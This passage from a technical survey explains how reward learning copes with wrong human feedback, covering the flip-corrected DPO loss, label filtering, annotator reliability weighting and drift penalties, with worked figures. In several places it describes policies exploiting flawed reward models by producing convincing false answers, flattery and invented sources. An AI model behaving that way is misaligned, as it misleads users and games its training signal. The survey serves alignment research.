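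| Uncertainty u | Program rates all cells | Program rates holes and goal | Person rates 10% of cells | Person rates 5% of cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,900 | 9,915 | 9,768 | 8,051 |
| 0.2 | 9,686 | 8,949 | 8,538 | 5,288 |
| 0.4 | 7,974 | 5,216 | 6,121 | 2,135 |
| 0.6 | 5,094 | 2,178 | 3,489 | 2,247 |
| 0.8 | 1,503 | 524 | 1,126 | 1,109 |

With an uncertainty of 0.4 or less, every kind of advice was significantly better than none. At 0.6 and above, the differences were no longer significant, although some averages were still several times as high as without advice.

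The adviser was one of the researchers and could see the whole map, and the experimenters set the level of uncertainty themselves. So the table shows what an agent loses by doubting a well-informed adviser. Testing whether stated doubt protects an agent from bad advice would require an adviser who was sometimes wrong and knew roughly when. Dagenais and David also suggest calculating uncertainty from distance, so that an adviser counts as less certain about cells far from their position. This would help when an adviser's ignorance follows a known pattern, but neither this nor asking advisers how certain they are would help when they are sure of a mistake about a nearby cell.

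### If the environment reward is wrong or missing

Advise, REPaIR and LUNAA rely on a correct environment reward to overrule a mistaken trainer. If the reward is wrong, as in the boat-racing game, they treat correct feedback as evidence that the trainer is mistaken. REPaIR could turn a person's punishment for circling into praise. The method of Yamagata and colleagues would rate the person as unreliable, and if the estimated consistency fell below 0.5, it would reverse all of that person's labels, including those that agree with the score.

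Yamagata and colleagues suggest that when a trainer's estimated reliability is low, the people running the system can investigate why, and may find that the reward function is at fault. But somebody has to check before the program acts on the estimate.

A correct reward also doesn't help if the agent never reaches it. If every episode ends in the same failure, all of REPaIR's recorded totals are equal and its formula divides 0 by 0. The agent has to succeed occasionally before it can judge the trainer, and on a hard task it may need the trainer's help to succeed.

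Without any environment reward, an agent can still compare trainers if most trainers are right and their mistakes are independent. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes a method that learns a trust value for each expert while learning the reward from their comparisons. On average, training pushes the trust in an expert who answers at random back towards 0. Whether trust in the other experts rises or falls depends on the reward learned so far. If that reward ranks behaviour in the reverse of the true order, reliable experts get the trust values that hostile ones should have, and vice versa. As in Everitt and colleagues' impossibility proof, only an assumption can decide between the two versions, in this case an assumption about the experts.

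## Limiting errors when people are the only source of reward

Annealing works by shifting control from the trainer's reward to the environment's, so it can't work when people give the only reward. Suppose a trainer in the five-cell corridor always gives +1 for left steps in cell 3 and −1 for right steps, and the agent never receives the 10 points at the goal. Halving the trainer's weight changes these rewards to +0.5 and −0.5, but left still looks better. At a weight of 0, both actions look the same and the agent stops learning.

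Lowering the weight does much the same in RLHF, where training maximises

predicted reward − β × drift from the starting model

and β sets the strength of the penalty. Halving the predicted reward leads to the same best policy as doubling β. The language model stays closer to its starting version, so it learns less from the correct labels as well as from the wrong ones.

A developer can still correct the labels, remove or down-weight the doubtful ones, or limit how far the policy follows them.

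### Correcting for a known rate of mistakes

Suppose people who judge carefully would prefer answer A to answer B 90% of the time, but annotators flip their label by accident with probability 0.2. The share of labels that favour A is then

0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.74

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 90% preference for A over B means a reward gap of 2.20, while a 74% preference means a gap of only 1.05. If the true preference is 90% but mistakes lower it to 74% in the labels, a reward model fitted to them still ranks A above B but understates the gap by about half.

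Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derive a loss that removes this effect. Let L(A, B) be the usual loss when the label favours A, and L(B, A) the loss when it favours B. They look for a new loss that, averaged over correct and flipped labels, equals the usual loss on the correct label. Call the new loss X when the label favours A and Y when it favours B. With a flip rate of e, the two conditions are:

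(1 − e)X + eY = L(A, B) if A is the correct label

(1 − e)Y + eX = L(B, A) if B is the correct label

Multiplying the first equation by 1 − e and the second by e, then subtracting, removes Y. Since (1 − e)² − e² = 1 − 2e, the result is

X = [(1 − e) L(A, B) − e L(B, A)] / (1 − 2e)

With e = 0.2, the loss is 1.33 times the usual loss for the labelled preference minus 0.33 times the loss for the opposite one. Fitting a model with this loss corrects the observed 0.74 to (0.74 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.90.

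An older, conservative version has a plus sign in place of the minus and does not divide by 1 − 2e. In this example it would lead the model to 0.64, further from the truth than the raw labels. It makes the model more cautious, which can stop it from memorising wrong labels, but it doesn't correct for the flipped labels.

Chowdhury and colleagues developed their loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO), one of the direct alignment methods, but the correction also works for a reward model. They flipped preference labels in a film-review task and in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, and report that the corrected loss was more robust to these errors than plain DPO and its conservative version.

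### Where the correction fails

In Chowdhury and colleagues' theory, the limit on the policy's error is proportional to the factor 1 / (1 − 2e) and shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. The number of labels needed to reach the same limit therefore grows with the square of this factor.

| Flip rate | Factor | Labels needed, compared with no flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.25 | 1.6 times |
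| 0.2 | 1.67 | 2.8 times |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 times |
| 0.4 | 5 | 25 times |
| 0.45 | 10 | 100 times |

At a flip rate of 0.5 the formula divides by 0, because the labels are coin tosses and contain nothing to recover.

The correction also needs the right value of e. If the true rate is 0.2 and the developer assumes 0.1, the model arrives at (0.74 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.80, which is better than the uncorrected 0.74 but still too low. If the developer assumes 0.3, the formula gives 1.10, which isn't a probability. In that case the loss keeps falling as the reward gap grows, so training pushes the model towards unlimited confidence in A.

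Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their theory that the developer knows the flip rate. In practice they choose it by cross-validation, training with several rates and comparing the results on held-back data. If the held-back labels contain the same mistakes, this may not identify the correct rate. A true preference of 0.90 with 20% flips produces the same proportion of labels for each option as a true preference of 0.74 with no flips, so the developer needs some labels known to be correct, or an assumption about what true preferences look like.

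The correction also requires the flips to be random. Suppose annotators are wrong 20% of the time on average but 70% of the time on one type of prompt. If the true preference on that type is 0.90, the labels give 0.34. Correcting for the 20% average changes this to 0.23, which makes the systematic error worse.

### A different flip rate for each example

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, drop the assumption of a single rate. If p is the probability the model gives to the labelled preference, their loss for one comparison is

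−log [(1 − e) p + e (1 − p)]

where e is now an estimate for that comparison. A small module calculates it from the two answers' lengths, from how improbable the language model finds them, and from the rewards the model currently implies for them.

The table shows how strongly a label pushes the model towards the annotator's choice when the model gives that choice a probability of only 0.2.

| Estimated flip rate for this comparison | Push |
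|---|---|
| 0 (plain DPO) | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.8 | −0.14 |

A comparison with a flip rate of 0.5 has no effect, and if the rate is above 0.5, the model learns the opposite of the label. The corrected loss with a fixed rate of 0.2 would give this label a push of 1.13, more than plain DPO does. The corrected loss relies on the many correct labels to cancel the wrong ones, whereas the new loss reduces the influence of each suspicious label separately.

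The module and the language model have to learn from each other, which could go wrong if both start out inaccurate. Xu and colleagues rely on the observation that neural networks learn general patterns before they memorise individual wrong labels. They first train the language model briefly, use its early judgements to train the module, and then alternate between the two. In one test, skipping the brief initial training reduced accuracy from 97–99% to 77–85%.

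For the main tests they flipped labels in two public datasets according to features of the answers, then measured how often the trained model agreed with the original labels on new comparisons. These are the results for UltraFeedback with a language model of about a billion parameters:

| Labels flipped | Plain DPO | Conservative loss | Corrected loss, fixed rate | Rate per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
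| 0% | 68.2% | 67.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| 10% | 61.8% | 62.6% | 65.9% | 67.2% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 59.0% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| 30% | 55.4% | 56.7% | 56.9% | 71.0% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 53.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |

At 40% flips, the corrected loss with a fixed rate did worse than chance, as the arithmetic for systematic errors would suggest. The quality of the written answers differed much less. Another language model compared each trained model's answers with those of its starting version, and at 40% flips the new loss won 69.8% of comparisons, against 67.1% for the conservative loss. The gap was much larger on the second dataset, HH_Golden, at 78.6% against 49.1%. The new loss also did best with two larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

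These tests favor the method. Xu and colleagues generated the flips with the same kind of formula that the module uses to estimate them, although they handicapped the module by giving it only the length features. They flipped every comparison above a threshold, so the mistakes followed a simple rule, which real annotators' mistakes may not. The module's features also don't distinguish one answer from the other. It can therefore learn that labels are unreliable when two answers differ greatly in length, but not that annotators tend to pick the longer one, which is probably the more common fault.

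### Detecting wrong signals with a small clean set

A developer can look for wrong labels and remove or reverse them, instead of correcting for flips in the loss. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) compares 13 methods of doing this for language models. The methods find suspicious labels by prompting another language model, by checking the labels against reward models, or by using simpler rules of thumb.

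*CANDERE-COACH* (Li, Das and Taylor, 2024) checks for mistakes while an agent learns from a trainer's +1 and −1. Before the agent starts learning, the method uses a few examples known to be correct to train a classifier, a network that predicts whether an action deserves praise or punishment. The agent then learns as in Deep COACH, except that the classifier checks each batch of stored feedback before the agent learns from it.

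The check ranks the signals by the classifier's loss. If the classifier is 95% sure that an action deserves praise, a +1 from the trainer has a loss of 0.05 and a −1 has a loss of 3.0. If the error rate is known to be 30%, the program keeps the 70% of signals with the lowest loss. It reverses some of those with the highest loss, since the opposite of a wrong yes-or-no signal must be right. The agent and the classifier then learn from the cleaned batch.

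Li and colleagues tested this on balancing a pole on a cart, fetching a key to unlock a door, and playing *Lunar Lander*. A program gave the agent a limited number of feedback signals. With 30% of them wrong, the method did better than plain Deep COACH in all three tasks. With 40% wrong, it still did best, but the results with the pole became unstable and the lander didn't reach the score that counts as a successful landing. Without the step that reverses suspicious signals, the method failed in *Lunar Lander* even with 30% wrong.

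The clean set was small, between 25 and 40 examples for the pole, but the method depended on it. When the starting examples also contained mistakes, the method still worked at error rates of 10% and 20% but began to perform poorly at 30%.

It also needs the error rate as an input. Li (2024) acknowledges in *CANOR COACH*, the thesis behind this work, that this rate is hard to obtain for human teachers and proposes counting contradictions to estimate it. If a trainer praises an action in one state and punishes it in a similar one, at least one of the signals is probably wrong. Like LUNAA's consistency indicator, the count would miss a trainer who approves of every left step in cell 3. The classifier could catch this mistake only if its clean examples covered cell 3 or a similar state. Li and colleagues made every signal equally likely to be wrong, and they leave other kinds of error and a study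 with people to future work.

### Leaving out labels that don't fit

Pan and colleagues built a filter for reward models called SelectiveRM that needs no clean examples. It compares each label with the reward model's predictions for similar answers, using optimal transport, a branch of mathematics about the cheapest way to match two collections. Here one collection contains the labelled answers and the other contains the same answers with the reward model's predictions. The cost of matching a labelled answer i with a predicted answer j is

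distance between the two texts + difference between label i and prediction j

A label and a prediction match well if their texts mean similar things and the two agree. Suppose five answers are nearly identical, and annotators labelled four of them good and one bad. If the reward model predicts "good" for all five, the bad label has no good match. Ordinary optimal transport has to match everything, so the model would have to change its predictions to fit that label. SelectiveRM matches only a set share of the data and leaves out the worst matches. The reward model then learns from the matched labels, and the program repeats the matching as the predictions change.

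Pan and colleagues flipped labels in three datasets that had low estimated error rates and compared SelectiveRM with ordinary training and 15 other methods. The table shows the average squared error on unmodified test labels.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Best other method | SelectiveRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.083 | 0.066 | 0.063 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.120 | 0.108 | 0.107 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.089 | 0.062 | 0.057 |

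Most of the gain came from leaving labels out. On HelpSteer, a version that left labels out without comparing the texts reached 0.065, and a version that compared the texts but had to match everything reached 0.067.

They also used the reward models to train two language models and had DeepSeek-V3 judge the safety of the answers. A reward model with a third less error made the language models only slightly safer. Qwen2.5-7B's safety score rose from 0.727 to 0.745, from 0.217 to 0.268 and from 0.658 to 0.684 on the three tests, and the gains for LLaMA2-7B were smaller.

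The developer still has to choose what share of labels to keep. The best choice was roughly the share that were correct, so choosing it amounts to estimating the unknown error rate. SelectiveRM also relies on correct labels agreeing with their neighbours more often than wrong ones do. Pan and colleagues concede that mistakes resembling a regular pattern could defeat it. For example, if most annotators think that a confident medical answer is a good one, the label from the one annotator who noticed the error will disagree with its neighbours, and SelectiveRM may discard it.

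### Estimating each annotator's reliability

When several people judge the same comparisons, a developer can weight each person's judgments by how reliable that person seems to be. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) adapts a statistical method from 1979 to do this. The method starts with a rough guess at the correct answers, scores each annotator by how often they match it, uses the scores to improve the guess, and repeats until the results stop changing.

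Suppose one annotator with an estimated reliability of 90% prefers answer A, and two with 60% prefer B. Ignoring ties, and starting from even odds, the odds in favour of A are

(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6) × (0.4 / 0.6) = 4

so A is the better answer with a probability of 80%, although a majority vote would choose B. The full method records more than one number per person. For each annotator it estimates how often they answer A, B or "tie" when the correct answer is A, and likewise for the other two cases, so it can recognise someone who avoids committing to a preference. Yamagata and colleagues estimated the reliability of several trainers in a similar way, but their agent could also draw on environment reward. Here the only evidence about one annotator is what the others said.

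The program drops comparisons whose most probable answer is a tie. It gives each of the rest a weight based on how much the reliable annotators agree. With the formula's scaling constant set to 1 and five equally reliable annotators, a unanimous comparison gets a weight of 0.88, a 4–1 split 0.64 and a 3–2 split 0.51.

Huang and colleagues added this reliability weighting to three direct alignment methods, using two language models and two datasets, MultiPref (10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators) and HelpSteer2 (11,824 comparisons). They report three win rates against versions of GPT-4 for each combination, 36 in total. Reliability weighting improved 32 of them, 15 significantly, and slightly lowered the other four. With DPO and Llama-3-8B on MultiPref, for example, it raised the win rate on the Arena-Hard test from 43.7% to 46.6%. Weighting by agreement alone, without estimating who was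 reliable, lowered the win rate to 42.5%.

HelpSteer2 doesn't record who gave which label, so Huang and colleagues treated all the first labels in the list as one annotator's, all the second labels as another's, and so on up to six. They found consistent differences between the six positions, and most results still improved. But a position may combine labels from many people, and its score would then be an average that can't identify a careless annotator. The largest gains on this dataset came from improving a method that had performed very badly. SimPO alone reduced Llama-3-8B's Arena-Hard win rate from 36.9% to 6.1%. With reliability weighting, the win rate was 26.1%, still well below the 36.9% it had before training.

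Scores can be misleading even when they are linked to individual annotators. Some MultiPref annotators had very low scores mainly because they had labelled too few comparisons for a stable estimate.

Comparisons can also be weighted by what annotators say about their own choices. Some datasets record whether one answer is slightly or significantly better. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe how developers use these ratings, including one method that counts the strongest preferences three times as much as the weakest. They criticise such hand-picked numbers and propose learning from the data how large a reward gap each rating implies. Giving strong preferences more weight also gives more influence to mistakes that annotators are sure of. When Huang and colleagues removed the comparisons that MultiPref annotators had felt least confident about, the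 Arena-Hard result improved to 45.2%, half the gain from reliability estimation.

### Shared errors and minority views

Estimating reliability from agreement can penalize the most accurate annotator when the others share a mistake. Suppose four annotators judge 100 comparisons. Three of them share a misconception about 30 of the comparisons and are right about the rest, while the fourth is right about all 100. The three always agree with each other, so the iteration settles on a reliability of 100% for each of them and 70% for the fourth. It then gives her judgments less weight on other topics too.

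The same calculation, like the label-checking tool Cleanlab, can treat people who honestly hold a minority view as careless. Huang and colleagues' method also raised the share of comparisons treated as ties from 12% to 29% on MultiPref and from 12% to 32% on HelpSteer2. They regard these as ambiguous cases that would have confused the model. Some may instead be cases where people want different things, and dropping them removes both sides' views from training.

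Huang and colleagues reply that their "true preference" is only a statistical summary of conflicting judgements and isn't meant to impose one objectively correct answer. This describes the mathematics fairly, but the language model still trains on the summary as if it were the answer. A better defence is that dropping a disputed comparison doesn't favour the majority, because the model gets no training signal from it. This defence doesn't cover the comparisons where the method settles on the majority's answer, and what the model learns from those carries over to similar prompts.

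Correcting an error that annotators share requires evidence from outside the group. A few dozen expert-checked answers could serve the same purpose as the clean examples in CANDERE-COACH, as long as they cover the topics people get wrong. To account for minority views, a developer can estimate reliability separately for each type of prompt, or fit separate reward models to groups that consistently disagree. The developer must still choose whose preference the model should follow, but these methods make that choice visible, whereas a filter hides it.

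### The drift penalty

Some errors will survive every filter, so developers also limit how far the policy can pursue the reward. With the penalty β, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

starting probability × e^(reward / β)

Suppose a language model initially gives a good answer to some prompt 10% of the time, an ordinary one 89.9% of the time, and a convincing but false one 0.1% of the time. The reward model correctly scores the good answer 2 and the ordinary one 0, but mistakenly scores the false one 5.

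| β | Good answer | Ordinary answer | False answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19% | 3% | 78% |
| 1 | 41% | 50% | 8% |
| 2 | 23% | 76% | 1% |
| 5 | 14% | 86% | 0.3% |

A weak penalty lets the mistake dominate what the model learns, while a strong one prevents nearly all learning. If the reward model had scored the false answer very low, a β of 0.5 would have produced the good answer 86% of the time. A developer who sets a stronger penalty to guard against an unknown error gives up some of that performance if the error turns out not to exist.

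The penalty protects best against errors in rating answers that the model rarely gives. Overrating an answer by 1 point multiplies its odds by e^(1/β), or 2.7 when β is 1. An answer with an initial probability of 0.1% stays below 0.3%, but one that starts at 20% rises to about 40%. If a model already tends to flatter and annotators like it, the penalty does little to prevent more flattery.

The experimental evidence for this theory is mixed. DPO's formula includes the starting model, while SimPO's does not. On HelpSteer2, where SimPO made Llama-3-8B much worse, DPO barely changed its Arena-Hard result (35.0%, against 36.9% before training). On MultiPref, though, SimPO did far better than DPO, with a win rate of 60.5% against DPO's 35.6% on a test that corrects for length. These results fit the idea that staying close to the starting model limits both harm and benefit. But SimPO also differs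 from DPO in other ways, and in Xu and colleagues' tests with 40% of labels flipped, it wrote worse answers than DPO with Llama-3.1-8B and better ones with Mistral-7B.

### Early stopping

A developer can stop training the reward model before it memorises wrong labels, or stop training the policy before it exploits the reward model. Stopping reward-model training early relies on the same observation as Xu and colleagues' warm-up, that networks learn general patterns first. This helps with scattered mistakes, but a systematic error is itself a general pattern, so the model may learn it early. Training may also stop before the model learns from correct labels about rare cases.

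Pan and colleagues' results suggest that stopping training early isn't enough. They stopped every method after 30 passes through the data without improvement, and ordinary training still had the largest error on all three datasets.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton's results suggest that stopping policy training early can help, because the true reward they measured rose and then fell. Li and colleagues saw something similar with wrong feedback. When Deep COACH could use only 1,000 signals to learn to balance the pole, agents trained on very noisy feedback improved at first and then got worse, so stopping at the peak would have kept the better policy.

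Without a true reward to measure, developers can't easily tell when the policy's performance has peaked, because the reward model's score and people's approval can both keep rising afterwards. A developer who stops training early to be safe gives up whatever the policy would still have learned correctly.

### Fresh labels on the current policy

Labels collected before training describe the starting model's answers. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that comparisons between the final policy's answers would fit the theory better but are hard to obtain, because that policy doesn't exist yet. Their guarantee holds only if the starting model's answers cover the relevant possibilities well. Labels collected during training can cover the policy's newer answers. If the policy has learned to invent sources because the reward model overrates them, annotators will see these answers and can mark them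 down.

The closest evidence comes from Li and colleagues. With unlimited feedback on what the agent was currently doing, Deep COACH slowly learned to balance the pole even when 40% of the signals were wrong, but it failed when limited to 1,000 signals. In the door task at the same error rate, the agent's score reached about 0.4 with unlimited feedback and 0.2 with a limit of 500 signals. The agents with unlimited feedback had both more signals and newer ones, so the comparison doesn't show how much each helped.

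Another of their tests comes closer to isolating the effect of unfamiliar states. With an error rate of 30%, a classifier that learned only from its 25 starting examples got worse at spotting wrong feedback as the agent reached states it hadn't seen before. A classifier that kept learning from the filtered feedback improved until about 95% of the signals it passed on were correct. A reward model that is never updated probably also becomes less accurate as the agent reaches new states.

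Collecting fresh labels doesn't sacrifice useful learning, as a drift penalty or an early stop can, but it takes people's time. According to the theory, a flip rate of 0.4 means collecting 25 times as many labels as with careful annotators. The new labels also come from the same kind of people as the old ones. Wen, Zhong and colleagues found that evaluators accepted more wrong answers from a model after RLHF than before it, so the newest labels may be the least accurate unless annotators get more time, better tools or expert help.
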